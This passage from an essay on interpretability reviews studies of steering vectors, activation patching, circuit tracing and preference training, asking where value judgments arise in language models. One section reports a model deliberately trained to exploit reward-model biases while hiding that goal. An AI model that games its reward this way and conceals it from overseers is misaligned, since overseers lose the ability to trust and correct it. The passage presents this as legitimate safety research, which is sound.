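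In real networks, later layers respond to a steering vector and change it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a separate steering vector for each layer by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at many different layers improved accuracy by similar amounts. One possible explanation is that an early vector reaches later layers as a copy of the vectors trained there. To test this, the researchers steered at an early layer, measured the resulting shift at each later layer, and compared it with the vector trained for that layer.

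The early push and the late layer's own vector were nearly at right angles, so the early push did not simply supply that vector in advance. Because different directions can have the same effect, Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be at right angles to the originals. These worked less well, which suggests that direction matters and that vectors at different depths rely on different mechanisms.

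The clearest contrast was with the last layer, where the vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt, without steering any layer, gave about three quarters of the same improvement. In a sweep that recorded only accuracy, this vector would have seemed to improve the model's reasoning.

This experiment shows that steering can work at two depths even when the network represents different things at each. It did not test values, however, and nobody has shown that valence or preference vectors change in the same way from earlier to later layers.

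Steering that works can also put a network in a state it would never reach by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Llama model ten examples of English words with their Spanish translations, but shuffled the translations so that "dog" might go with "gato" (cat). Adding a steering vector could restore correct translation. They then compared the change made by the vector with the change that correct examples produce at the same layer.

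The vector was 26 times as large as the natural change. At full size, it had 82 per cent of the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer, and at the natural size it had 2 per cent. In a Qwen model that had to put verbs into the past tense, the vector was 77 times the natural size, and reducing it to the natural size cut its effect from 54 per cent to 1 per cent. Qwen also responded at least as strongly to equally large vectors built for other purposes, so the vector's success in that model is weak evidence even about what the direction means.

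Both settings were hand-picked and concern words rather than values. Still, any claim that a steering vector recreates a model's own evaluation needs this comparison. If a "bad" vector is 50 times as large as the difference between the model's activations on stories about cruel and kind nurses, it may control the model's verdict without resembling anything the model does when it reads about cruelty.

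### Why early failure doesn't show their absence

If steering fails at layer 4, the problem may be the vector. A vector from the middle of the network can fail there because early layers use different directions, as Gemma's preference probes suggest. A vector computed at layer 4 can fail because of the token it came from. Raj's method takes activations from the answer token. At an early layer, few attention blocks have brought in information from the question, so those activations may reflect little more than the answer's own letter or word. The difference between the two answers' activations would then contain hardly anything about the behaviour, even if early layers represent it on other tokens.

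*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares steering vectors taken from the prompt alone, from the prompt with an answer, and from the answer alone. The story's tokens, in sentences that control for vocabulary, would be the most promising source of a vector for an early evaluation of the nurse.

Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for each layer, which makes a failure to steer stronger evidence because the result doesn't depend on choosing good examples. If a trained vector changed the verdict at layer 12 but not at layer 4, the later layers probably couldn't use a single vector added at layer 4. That would be evidence against an early evaluation along a single direction, but an early evaluation could still be spread over many directions or appear only on certain tokens.

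### Does steering change the facts or only the decision?

Most steering studies record what the model decides, but the criteria for penetration require a different measurement. To find out whether an evaluation changes how the network processes its input, researchers need to ask the model what is in the input.

One test could use a story in which a nurse fails to give a painkiller and the reason is unclear. The researcher would add a "bad" vector to the story's tokens at one layer, switch the steering off, and then ask in separate runs whether the nurse was wrong, whether she knew the patient was in pain, whether she was wearing a uniform, and what the story's exact wording was. The researcher would check the answers by applying a probe for intent to the story's tokens at layers after the steered one.

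| What changes | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The verdict, but neither the facts nor the probe | The push affects judgment alone |
| The verdict and the nurse's apparent intent, but not the uniform or the wording | The evaluation influences a related fact, as penetration requires |
| The uniform and the wording as well | The push has damaged the representation of the story |
| Every answer moves towards the same word | Response bias |

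Repeating the test at every layer, with reversed and random vectors as controls, would show how late steering can still change the model's representation of the facts. If layers 1 to 12 settle how the model represents the nurse's intent, steering at layer 20 could make the verdict harsher but would come too late to change that representation. Even a clear positive result would show only that an inserted evaluation can alter how the model represents the facts. The researcher would still have to find an evaluation of similar size at that depth in a run without steering.

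Shih and colleagues demonstrate a good way to check that a network uses an altered fact. They trained a language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its current state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the written token. The model computed the next state from the altered value in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent after random changes. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

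The nurse's story allows a similar check. If the network has come to represent the omission as deliberate, its other answers should reflect that. For instance, it should predict that she will do the same on the next shift, not merely describe her more harshly.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, came closest to running such a test on an evaluation. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt. Steering along either direction made chat models refuse harmless requests. To separate the two, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal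 direction mostly left it at "No".

The result for harmfulness is convincing, because steering that normally produces a refusal produced an affirmative answer here. The result for refusal is weaker. In the comments on a LessWrong post of the same title, the researchers explain that the refusal direction mostly encodes a tendency to output refusal words, and "No" can be one of them. Steering may therefore have kept the answer at "No" by making that word more likely, however the model judged the request. Asking whether the request was *harmless* would settle this, because a model whose judgment hadn't changed would then answer "Certainly".

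Whether a request could cause harm is also a judgment, or close to one. Zhao and colleagues did not check how the steered model interpreted the request, so a model that called a cake recipe harmful might have judged the recipe differently or misread it as something else. Their comparison also separates harmfulness from refusal by token position, so it doesn't show at which depth either arises.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested what Anthropic's Claude models could report about their input. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and, about two thirds of the way through the network, added a vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", to the sentence's tokens. At moderate strengths, the model could both copy the sentence correctly and name the added word.

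However, copying is an easy test, both here and in Berg and Kaiser's zone experiment. Steering at layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged at the steered tokens, and those layers still encode the words. The model could therefore reproduce a sentence perfectly even if steering had changed how its later layers represent the events.

Another experiment in the Claude study comes closer to the kind of fact at issue with the nurse, whether an act was deliberate. The researchers inserted a random word into the model's response, then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If they had added the vector for that word to the earlier tokens, the model more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. The text was the same in both cases, so the internal change had altered the answer. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle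 of the network, and it disappeared when they added the vector only after the inserted word.

But the added vector represented a word rather than an evaluation, and having a word in mind beforehand is real evidence of having meant to say it. The experiment shows that changing an internal state can change the answer about intent, but not that an evaluation can bias that answer. Neither these studies nor the emotion steering by Sofroniew and colleagues compared how an evaluation affects facts and verdicts at several depths, so the best-designed test of penetration in language models has not been done yet.

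### Choosing a layer

A developer who only wants to change behaviour doesn't need to know where a value is located. They can try steering at each layer with equal relative strength, choose a layer using some examples, and confirm the effect on others. For broad behaviours, the middle third of the layers is a sensible place to start, though the best layer can be deeper, as in Qwen2.5. Agreement among the contrasting examples can narrow the search. The late layers are better for controlling a particular word.

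The developer should also test abilities that weren't used to choose the settings. Raj limited the losses on three standard benchmarks to 3 percentage points, but accuracy on school mathematics problems still fell by about 10 points on average. Multiple-choice results can also be misleading. When the steered models wrote free-form answers, steering either towards or away from hallucination (making things up) slightly increased it.

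The choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of layer. Steering can correct how a model processes a request only if it is applied to the request's tokens, and then only from the chosen layer upwards. Steering that begins with the answer is too late, because the model has already processed the request.

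## What do circuit studies show about the path from input to value-laden output?

A circuit study starts from something a network does by itself, such as refusing a request, and works backwards through the steps that produced it. Steering instead shows how a network responds to a change that researchers add. If early layers hold only facts and later layers add an evaluation, a good enough trace should show where the evaluation enters.

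### Tracing an answer back through the layers

Activation patching traces an answer one location at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A researcher could replace single activations in this run with those from a run where the prompt says "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The replacements that change the answer to "Sacramento" should be at the city's name in early layers and at the last word in late layers. This would show in which layers the information moves, but not whether the model computes "Texas" as an intermediate step.

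*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to show the steps between input and output. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the output of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with these features gives a "replacement model" whose parts people can often label. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes to correct for what the features miss, and they keep the attention weights from the original run.

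With attention fixed, the input to a feature *t* is a simple sum over the earlier nodes *s*:

input(*t*) = Σₛ *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is how active the earlier node is, and *w* is the strength of its connection to *t*. Suppose two features feed into one that promotes the word "Austin". A "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5, and a feature for naming a capital has an activity of 3 and a connection strength of 1. They contribute 2 and 3, so "Texas" supplies two fifths of the input. Repeating this calculation from the output back to the tokens gives the graph. Ameisen and colleagues then remove the weakest nodes, which makes the graph about ten times smaller but reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth.

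Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the real model weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

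Most of their graphs start with features for particular words, move to more abstract features and end with features that promote particular output words. But any feature can act on any later layer, and some first-layer features influence the output directly. A graph therefore shows the order of steps along each path, not a single depth at which the whole network switches from one kind of processing to another.

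### From dangerous topics to refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or for cleaning with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Neither product makes the request harmful by itself, so the verdict depends on the combination, as in the four cases of the nurse. However, this warning is so common that the model may store it as a familiar phrase.

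Lindsey and colleagues looked for a more general pattern by starting from a feature that responds to many kinds of harmful request and following its connections in both directions. It receives input from features that respond to particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, and sends output to features deeper in the model that promote refusal. In graphs for 200 harmful prompts, they also found several dozen strongly interconnected features that consistently influenced refusals.

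So the model represents the particular danger first, then the harmful request, then refusal, in successively deeper layers. This order doesn't show how far through the network each step occurs, since all three could fall within the middle third of the layers. The position in the text is clearer, because harmful-request features often become active on the line breaks after the user's message, where the model can draw on the whole request.

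The features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary text, while the harmful-request features respond mostly in dialogues between a user and an assistant. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pre-training, and later training connects them to a general category of requests to refuse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pre-training. In the hidden-valence experiment, preference training similarly seems to have connected an existing valence direction to choice.

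### A goal attached to the assistant character

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the computation in a model that Marks and colleagues had given a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented reports about biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The reports claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that were described in the reports but that it had not been trained to exploit.

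One feature represented these biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only in passages about them, but it was also active in each of 100 short dialogues labelled "Human" and "Assistant". When the same questions appeared without the labels, it was active in only one of them, a request for a poem. Five related features were active in 19 to 100 per cent of the dialogues and in at most 3 per cent of the unlabelled questions.

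Features for the dialogue format first activate the bias features. The bias features then combine with features for the subject, such as poetry or law, to activate features for adding a remark, which promote the remark's first words. For example, after writing a one-line poem, the model often added a rhyme about the task. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of this from about 48 to 12 per cent. In an answer about law schools, 42 per cent of completions told the user to call 911 and 56 per cent encouraged voting. Suppressing the bias features reduced the first figure to 6 per cent and the second to 0.

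The model's preference for chocolate came mostly from features for herbs and other ingredients, which promoted the word "chocolate" directly rather than through the bias features. Training had apparently built this preference into the model's processing of recipes as well as into its general goal.

This case fits neither picture well. The bias features are active whatever the user asks, so they don't depend on a prior assessment of the facts. They influence the reply by combining with features for the reply's subject. Since the label "Human" comes before the question, the goal might also be active while the model processes the question. The experiments measured the goal's effect on replies, so they don't show whether it changes how the model represents what the user said.

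### Good news and bad news at different depths

*Negative Before Positive* used activation patching to find where in a model good and bad news affect the reply. It tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers), Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers). Each of the 100 scenarios had three versions. In one scenario, for example, the user has been accepted into a PhD programme, has been rejected, or has only received an email about it. The score measured how strongly the model favoured warm next words, such as "congratulations", over flat or regretful ones, such as "noted" and "sorry".

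Copying activations from the good or bad version into the neutral run changed this score. The layer with the largest effect was typically 53 to 66 per cent of the way through the network for good news and 14 to 27 per cent for bad news. In one Llama example, the effects were concentrated in layers 8 to 15 for good news and layers 0 to 3 for bad.

A model that detected only the topic, such as PhD programmes, should respond the same way to good and bad news. The study therefore counted how often the score rose with good news and fell with bad news in the same scenario. This happened in 69 per cent of scenarios for Llama, 80 per cent for the smaller Qwen and 85 per cent for the larger one. The paper takes 50 per cent as chance, but a model that responded only to topic would almost never show this pattern, so the test rules out topic detection alone.

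The reversal rate adds little to the finding that the models usually respond in the right direction. Llama did so for 79 per cent of the good news and 88 per cent of the bad, and multiplying these gives 70 per cent, almost exactly its reversal rate. The same multiplication gives 79 and 85 per cent for the Qwen models. The test uses only the output, so it can't show at what depth a model distinguishes good from bad. It also can't rule out that the models are responding to single words. The paper suggests that words for bad outcomes may be easier to detect without context, which would more simply explain the early peak.

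The early peak could also come from the way the study chose the top layer. It defines the effect of a patch as the change in score, and the top layer as the one with the maximum effect. Bad news lowers the score, so if patching changed it by −0.2 at layer 3 and −3 at layer 12, layer 12 would matter more, but −0.2 is the higher number. If the study took the maximum literally, it would have picked the layers where bad news lowered the score least. An analysis based on the size of the change would show whether this explains the early peak.

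The steering results support the finding about good news better than the one about bad news. Adding the good-news direction at its middle-layer peak made the score more positive for 92 to 100 per cent of neutral prompts. The bad-news direction, taken from its early peak, had only a weak effect in the two Qwen models.

### Circuits for recognising emotions

In *From Syntax to Emotion*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) traced how Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B name the emotion in a text. They used 9,870 texts whose writers had labelled their own emotions. They added the words "the emotion implied is:" after each text and recorded the most active sparse autoencoder features at the last token.

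In one study, researchers sorted model features into syntax (such as punctuation), concepts (such as events and roles) and emotion. They counted a category as having emerged at the first of five consecutive layers where its activity exceeded 5 per cent of its maximum. Syntax emerged first, then concepts, then emotion. In the Gemma models, emotion features were mostly in the later layers.

Shu and colleagues then worked backwards from the answer, switching off late features to find the ones that changed it, then earlier features to find the ones that changed those late features. In Gemma-2-2B this left 105 features, 28 of them from the first two phases. Most of these 28 concerned syntax and affected more than four of the six emotions. On this evidence, the early part of the path supports general text processing and holds little that is specific to fear or joy.

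That result is less surprising given that the last token is a colon, where little information from the story is available in the first few layers. Early layers at "funeral" or "widow" could contain much more. The result also depends on how features are categorized, because a feature for bereavement counts as a concept even if it also marks the event as bad.

The models had no dedicated feature for disgust. They seem to identify it from features for related states, such as negative sentiment and emotional turmoil. So evaluation can come before the end of the path, because a general representation of something as bad can help a model identify a more specific emotion.

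*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) reports an earlier signal. Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that convey emotion without emotion words, such as a table set for two beside a small urn, and 96 neutral scenes on the same topics. Probes in the early layers of six models distinguished the two groups perfectly. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder, and probes did 1 to 7 per cent worse on these scenes than on texts with emotion words.

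Patching also separated the two abilities. Copying activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the new scenes helped the models name the right emotion, even when the source text expressed a different one. The activations apparently carried over a signal that the text was emotional, but not which emotion it expressed.

Keeman concludes that the models do more than spot keywords. But scenes without emotion words can still contain revealing words such as "urn". The study's baseline was also a fixed list of emotional terms, which is much weaker than a classifier trained on the words of the scenes. The early probe groups joy with grief, so it detects value-relevant content without distinguishing between the two emotions. This is compatible with emotion features emerging later, as Shu and colleagues describe.

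### Do the early steps evaluate or describe?

Every attribution graph starts from tokens, so its first nodes will look descriptive in any network. To find where values enter the path, we need to identify the first node that depends on whether something is good or bad. We can't do this from feature labels, because a label like "dangerous chemicals" could refer to either a fact about chemicals or a judgment of them.

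A better test would change the purpose of the request but keep the topic. For example, a hospital might ask for a poster telling cleaners never to mix bleach and ammonia. If the toxic-gas features were as active as before and the harmful-request features stayed inactive, that would suggest that the earlier nodes represent a danger and the later ones an evaluation of the request. Existing evidence tends to support this interpretation, since features for particular dangers also respond to mentions of those dangers in ordinary text, such as novels and safety leaflets. But it doesn't rule out a feature that marks danger as bad wherever it occurs.

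Even the harmful-request features may be too narrow to count as a general evaluation of harm. They respond to many kinds of harm, but mostly when a user asks an assistant for something. A general feature for badness should also distinguish the nurse's two wrong acts from her two right ones.

Graphs could also show whether an evaluation changes how the model represents the facts. On the path to refusal, influence runs from facts to verdict. Penetration would require a connection in the other direction, such as from a feature for "cruel" to a later feature for "on purpose". Suppressing "cruel" would then have to weaken "on purpose" while the text stayed the same.

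Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic. The model had to give the cosine of a large number and then multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved its answer away from 0.8. The model's reasoning is circular in the same way as Jill's reading of Jack's face, but it fails the criteria for penetration because the suggestion was part of the prompt and the change was in the model's written answer.

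A study in Anthropic's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, comes closer by describing a feature that responds to harm in a user's request. When a multiple-choice question followed a statement of harmful intent, this feature interfered with the attention heads that select the answer. Right and wrong options then received similar attention, and the model often chose a wrong one, so the response to harm changed which content the answer drew on. The model may still have represented the right option as right but failed to select it. A probe on the options could test this.

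### How much of a model the graphs explain

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successful ones. Even those cases cover a small part of what the model does. The main results also come from one small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The replacement model is another source of doubt. In an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Error nodes correct the mismatch on each prompt, but nobody can interpret them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts using a replacement score, which is roughly the share of the input's influence on the output that passes through features alone. The best design scored 0.62, so more than a third of the influence came from error nodes.

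That remainder could contain an early evaluation, so a graph with only descriptive early nodes is weak evidence that the early layers don't evaluate. A graph with an evaluative early node would be stronger evidence that they do, because researchers can suppress the node in the real model and check the result. Graphs also show what information attention moves between tokens but not why, so they miss any evaluation that works by redirecting attention.

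Studying a model's own neurons would avoid the replacement model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If that holds for evaluative neurons, evaluations at different depths would be easier to compare.

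Some leading interpretability groups no longer aim mainly for complete explanations of models. Google DeepMind's team described its move to more practical goals in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

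Translating activations into text has been easier, though Lindsey does not yet consider it reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Applied to an early layer, such a tool might describe the nurse as cruel even if the layer holds only the facts, because the copy that writes the description can also evaluate the nurse and might add "cruel" itself.

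## Does training on human preferences change early layers?

Any evaluation in the early layers of a standard transformer has to come from training, but tracing the computation in a finished model doesn't show how that evaluation arose. Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text that people wrote. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and continues with preference training or other reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers over worse ones.

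Pre-training might put human evaluations into early layers, because text is full of them. For example, a story about a nurse who withholds painkillers usually includes someone who is angry about it. Post-training might also put the assistant's own values there. That claim needs more evidence, because it requires both that post-training changes the early layers and that the change affects what the assistant chooses.

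### Moral directions before and after post-training

Yu and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used their directions for five moral areas, here contrasting about 200 one-sentence scenarios per area (such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play) with breaches of convention, and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral area. A post's score is its projection onto the direction, and the measure of success is

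separation = *W* / *s*

where *W* is how far, on average, the scores of one group of posts would have to move to match those of a comparison group, and *s* is the typical spread of scores within a group.

The separation was between 0.16 and 0.71 in all 35 combinations of base model and moral area, so pre-training is enough to produce these directions. But the effect is modest. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest separation, a post about the right moral area scored higher than a comparison post only about 66 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Each figure comes from the layer that gave the best result. Yu and colleagues checked that the scenarios had similar lengths and that the moral ones were not uniformly more negative in tone, but they did not measure how much separation vocabulary alone would produce, so it could explain much of the effect.

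Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others. Separation rose by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but fell by 0.09 to 0.34 across all five areas in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. These comparisons use the base model's best layer, which biases them toward showing a decrease, because a layer chosen for its high score will tend to score a little lower when measured again. But the same pattern appears when each version is measured at its own best layer, so the difference between model families is probably real.

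The directions also became more consistent in the Llama models. Moral posts should score higher than the comparison posts, but they scored lower at 33 per cent of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and at 4 per cent in the assistant version.

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found less change for emotions. Jeong computed vectors for 21 emotions in six pairs of base and assistant models and compared the maps of which emotions lie close together. In five pairs, the two maps correlated at 0.92 or more. In the sixth, Gemma-3-1B, the base model's map is unreliable because nearly all its activations pointed the same way. Pre-training evidently settled how these models arrange emotions, although a map based on word meanings alone would probably look similar.

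### An "authority" feature at layer 3

Yu and colleagues looked for the layers where moral concepts are clearest by measuring, at every fourth layer, how closely the ten best-matching sparse autoencoder features lined up with each moral direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the match was closest at layer 19 in the base version and layer 15 in the assistant version. These are consecutive sampled layers, and the two versions had different kinds of autoencoder, so post-training may not have caused the shift. In the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the match was close at layer 3, poor from layer 7 to layer 15, and closest at layer 23.

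The features behind Qwen's early peak are descriptive, although the peak looks like moral representation near the input. One layer 3 feature, which GPT-5.1 labelled "authority" and human reviewers approved, responds to mentions of governments and national leaders, including a passing reference to a government's climate adviser. Nothing in the examples suggests that it distinguishes a just government from a tyranny, or obedience from rebellion. In Llama's assistant version, another layer 3 feature labelled "authority" responds to the word "assistant" in job titles such as "assistant professor".

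On the Reddit posts, the separation in Qwen2.5-7B grew steadily from the early layers to the last ones, with no early peak. The results probably conflict because the authority direction at layer 3 lies close to features for a few words, such as "government", so it matches single features well but is poor at identifying posts about authority. Yu and colleagues had no autoencoder for the base version of this model, so they couldn't test whether post-training had created the feature. Pre-training seems more likely to have created it, since the feature would help any model predict news.

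There is good evidence, including from the OLMo probes, that pre-training makes value-relevant content readable in early layers. The evidence that pre-training puts evaluations there is much weaker, and consists mainly of signs that early layers encode whether a word is pleasant. Distinctions that depend on context were clearest in the middle layers.

### Steering a moral questionnaire

Yu and colleagues also steered the models during a standard questionnaire about moral concerns, adding a moral direction at the last token of each question. The added direction was up to 20 per cent of the usual size of the activations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral area, the ratings changed roughly in proportion to the size of the added direction.

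Post-training changed how strongly a push moved the models' ratings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42, so the largest push raised a rating on a five-point scale by about 0.08 before post-training and 0.28 after it. In Mistral-7B, the slope rose from 0.13 to 2.62. In the Qwen models it fell, typically to between a half and a quarter of its earlier value. A push away from authority and towards care shifted answers to a separate questionnaire on Schwartz's basic values in the expected direction in 76 per cent of cases. It moved the models' political self-description as expected in only 4 of 14.

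These results show that the directions can affect what a model says about morality. They don't show an effect on how it processes a scenario, because the push is applied at the last token, after the model has read everything else. The choice of layer is also hard to interpret, because Yu and colleagues picked the layer where a push of a fixed absolute length had the most effect, and the same length disturbs an early layer more. Most of the chosen layers were in the middle or later, but this selection method may explain why a check on general ability lists layer 3 for the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B.

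### How much each layer changes

Direct preference optimisation, the commonest form of preference training in these studies, works on pairs of replies to the same prompt. Let *p* be the probability that the model in training gives to a reply and *p*₀ the probability that it gave before this stage. Training increases

*β* [log(*p*/*p*₀ for the preferred reply) − log(*p*/*p*₀ for the rejected reply)]

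where *β* controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. If the preferred reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The formula contains only the probabilities of replies, so nothing in it tells the algorithm which layers to change. It can adjust any weight that helps.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after fine-tuning. Preference training and other reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged (to within 0.00001), while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent. In the two cases they examined layer by layer, one of which used direct preference optimisation, the changed weights were spread about evenly across the layers. So preference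 training does alter early layers, but a count of changed weights doesn't show how large the changes were or what they did.

Supervised fine-tuning has a clearer pattern. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,070 models in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. Weights changed more in layers nearer the output, but changes about 60% of the way through the network correlated most strongly with better performance. The number of dimensions that the activations effectively used hardly changed in the first half of the network.

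Activations show a similar pattern. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two models have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. In OLMo2-32B, the score between the base and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. For reinforcement learning, *PRISM* (2026) reports scores above 0.998 at every layer of three models.

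CKA can't show that post-training leaves values in early layers unchanged, because it depends only on how inputs lie relative to one another and so ignores reflections. If training reversed the sign of one direction in layer 5, so that stories once represented as good were now represented as bad and vice versa, the distances between stories would stay the same and CKA would still be exactly 1. Even a measure that detects reversals could miss a change in a direction that accounts for little of the variation in the inputs used in *PRISM*, which were ordinary web text and mathematics problems.

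*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared an assistant with its base model, using directions for properties such as how uncertain the model is about the next token. On text the assistant had not written, seven of its eight directions clearly resembled the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. On its own replies, all eight similarities were slightly negative. None of these properties concerns values, but the result suggests that a comparison on text the assistant didn't write can miss what post-training does to the model when it acts as the assistant. A change in the model's own preferences would matter most in that role.

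### Training one layer at a time

A more direct approach is to let preference training change only certain layers. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and applied direct preference optimisation to the first or last few of its 32 layers, with the rest frozen. The scores are the percentage of comparisons that the model's replies won on two benchmarks designed to reflect human preferences:

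| Layers trained on preferences | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Last layer | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Last three layers | 4.1 | 10.4 |
| First layer | 14.9 | 24.8 |
| First three layers | 16.4 | 25.3 |
| All layers | 20.2 | 26.2 |

Training the first layer alone gave about 70 per cent of the full gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 94 per cent on Arena-Hard. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.2-3B, with 9.5 on AlpacaEval 2 from training the first layer and 3.5 from training the last. Zhu and colleagues got the full gain by inserting a copy of the first layer at the bottom of the network and training that copy while leaving the original layers unchanged.

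The experiment shows that an early layer can carry the effect of preference training, but not that early layers do carry it when all layers are free to change. The first layer has an unusual advantage because its output passes through the 31 layers above it, which can already distinguish a helpful answer from an unhelpful one. A small change there could make them treat every prompt as one that calls for a careful, well-organised reply, much as an instruction at the top of the prompt would. The last layer can only reweight words that are already nearly decided.

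Zhu and colleagues' method also raises practical doubts. They trained the first and last layers at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, but the best rate for one may not suit the other. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a poor choice of rate cut the score after full training from 25 to 12. They also didn't train the middle layers separately.

The reverse experiment, freezing the early layers and training the rest, would show whether preference training needs to change them. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning for visual reasoning, freezing the late layers removed the gains, while freezing the early ones did no harm. This is compatible with the result for preferences, because training a first layer can be enough to produce a gain without being necessary for it, and reasoning about pictures may depend on different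 layers from replying in a way people like.

Chaudhury (2025) argues in *Alignment is Localized* that the middle layers matter most. Chaudhury copied activations from the assistant version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time, and measured how much more the base version then favoured the better of two replies. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16. But the activations at layer 8 include the output of all earlier layers, so the peak could come from changes that training made earlier, for example at layer 2. The study also used only one small model and 80 pairs of replies, so it is weak evidence about where training changes the model.

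### Does the assistant get its own values early?

Even if preference training changes the early layers, those changes may have little to do with values. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to study preference training in Gemma-2-2B and found that the training relied more on features for style and presentation than on features for concepts such as honesty. Better-organised replies could also explain the higher benchmark scores in the frozen-layer experiments. OLMo models fine-tuned on moral texts became no better at separating moral sentences from neutral ones than a copy fine-tuned on Darwin's writing.

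Some evidence suggests that post-training mostly connects existing evaluations to the model's behaviour, as preference training seems to have done in the hidden-valence experiment. Lee, Bai and colleagues found something similar in an earlier study of GPT-2, published in 2024. Preference training left the weights that promote toxic words nearly intact, and made the model less toxic through small changes elsewhere that kept it from activating those weights.

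The evidence that preference training adds values to early layers is therefore weak. Preference training changes some early weights, and changing only those weights can alter behaviour, but no study described here has found an evaluation in the early layers that the assistant has and the base model lacks. A study could look for one by running both models on the four cases of the nurse and the painkiller, probing the first third of the layers, and then replacing the assistant's early layers with the base model's to see whether its choices change.

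### Perceptual learning or penetration?

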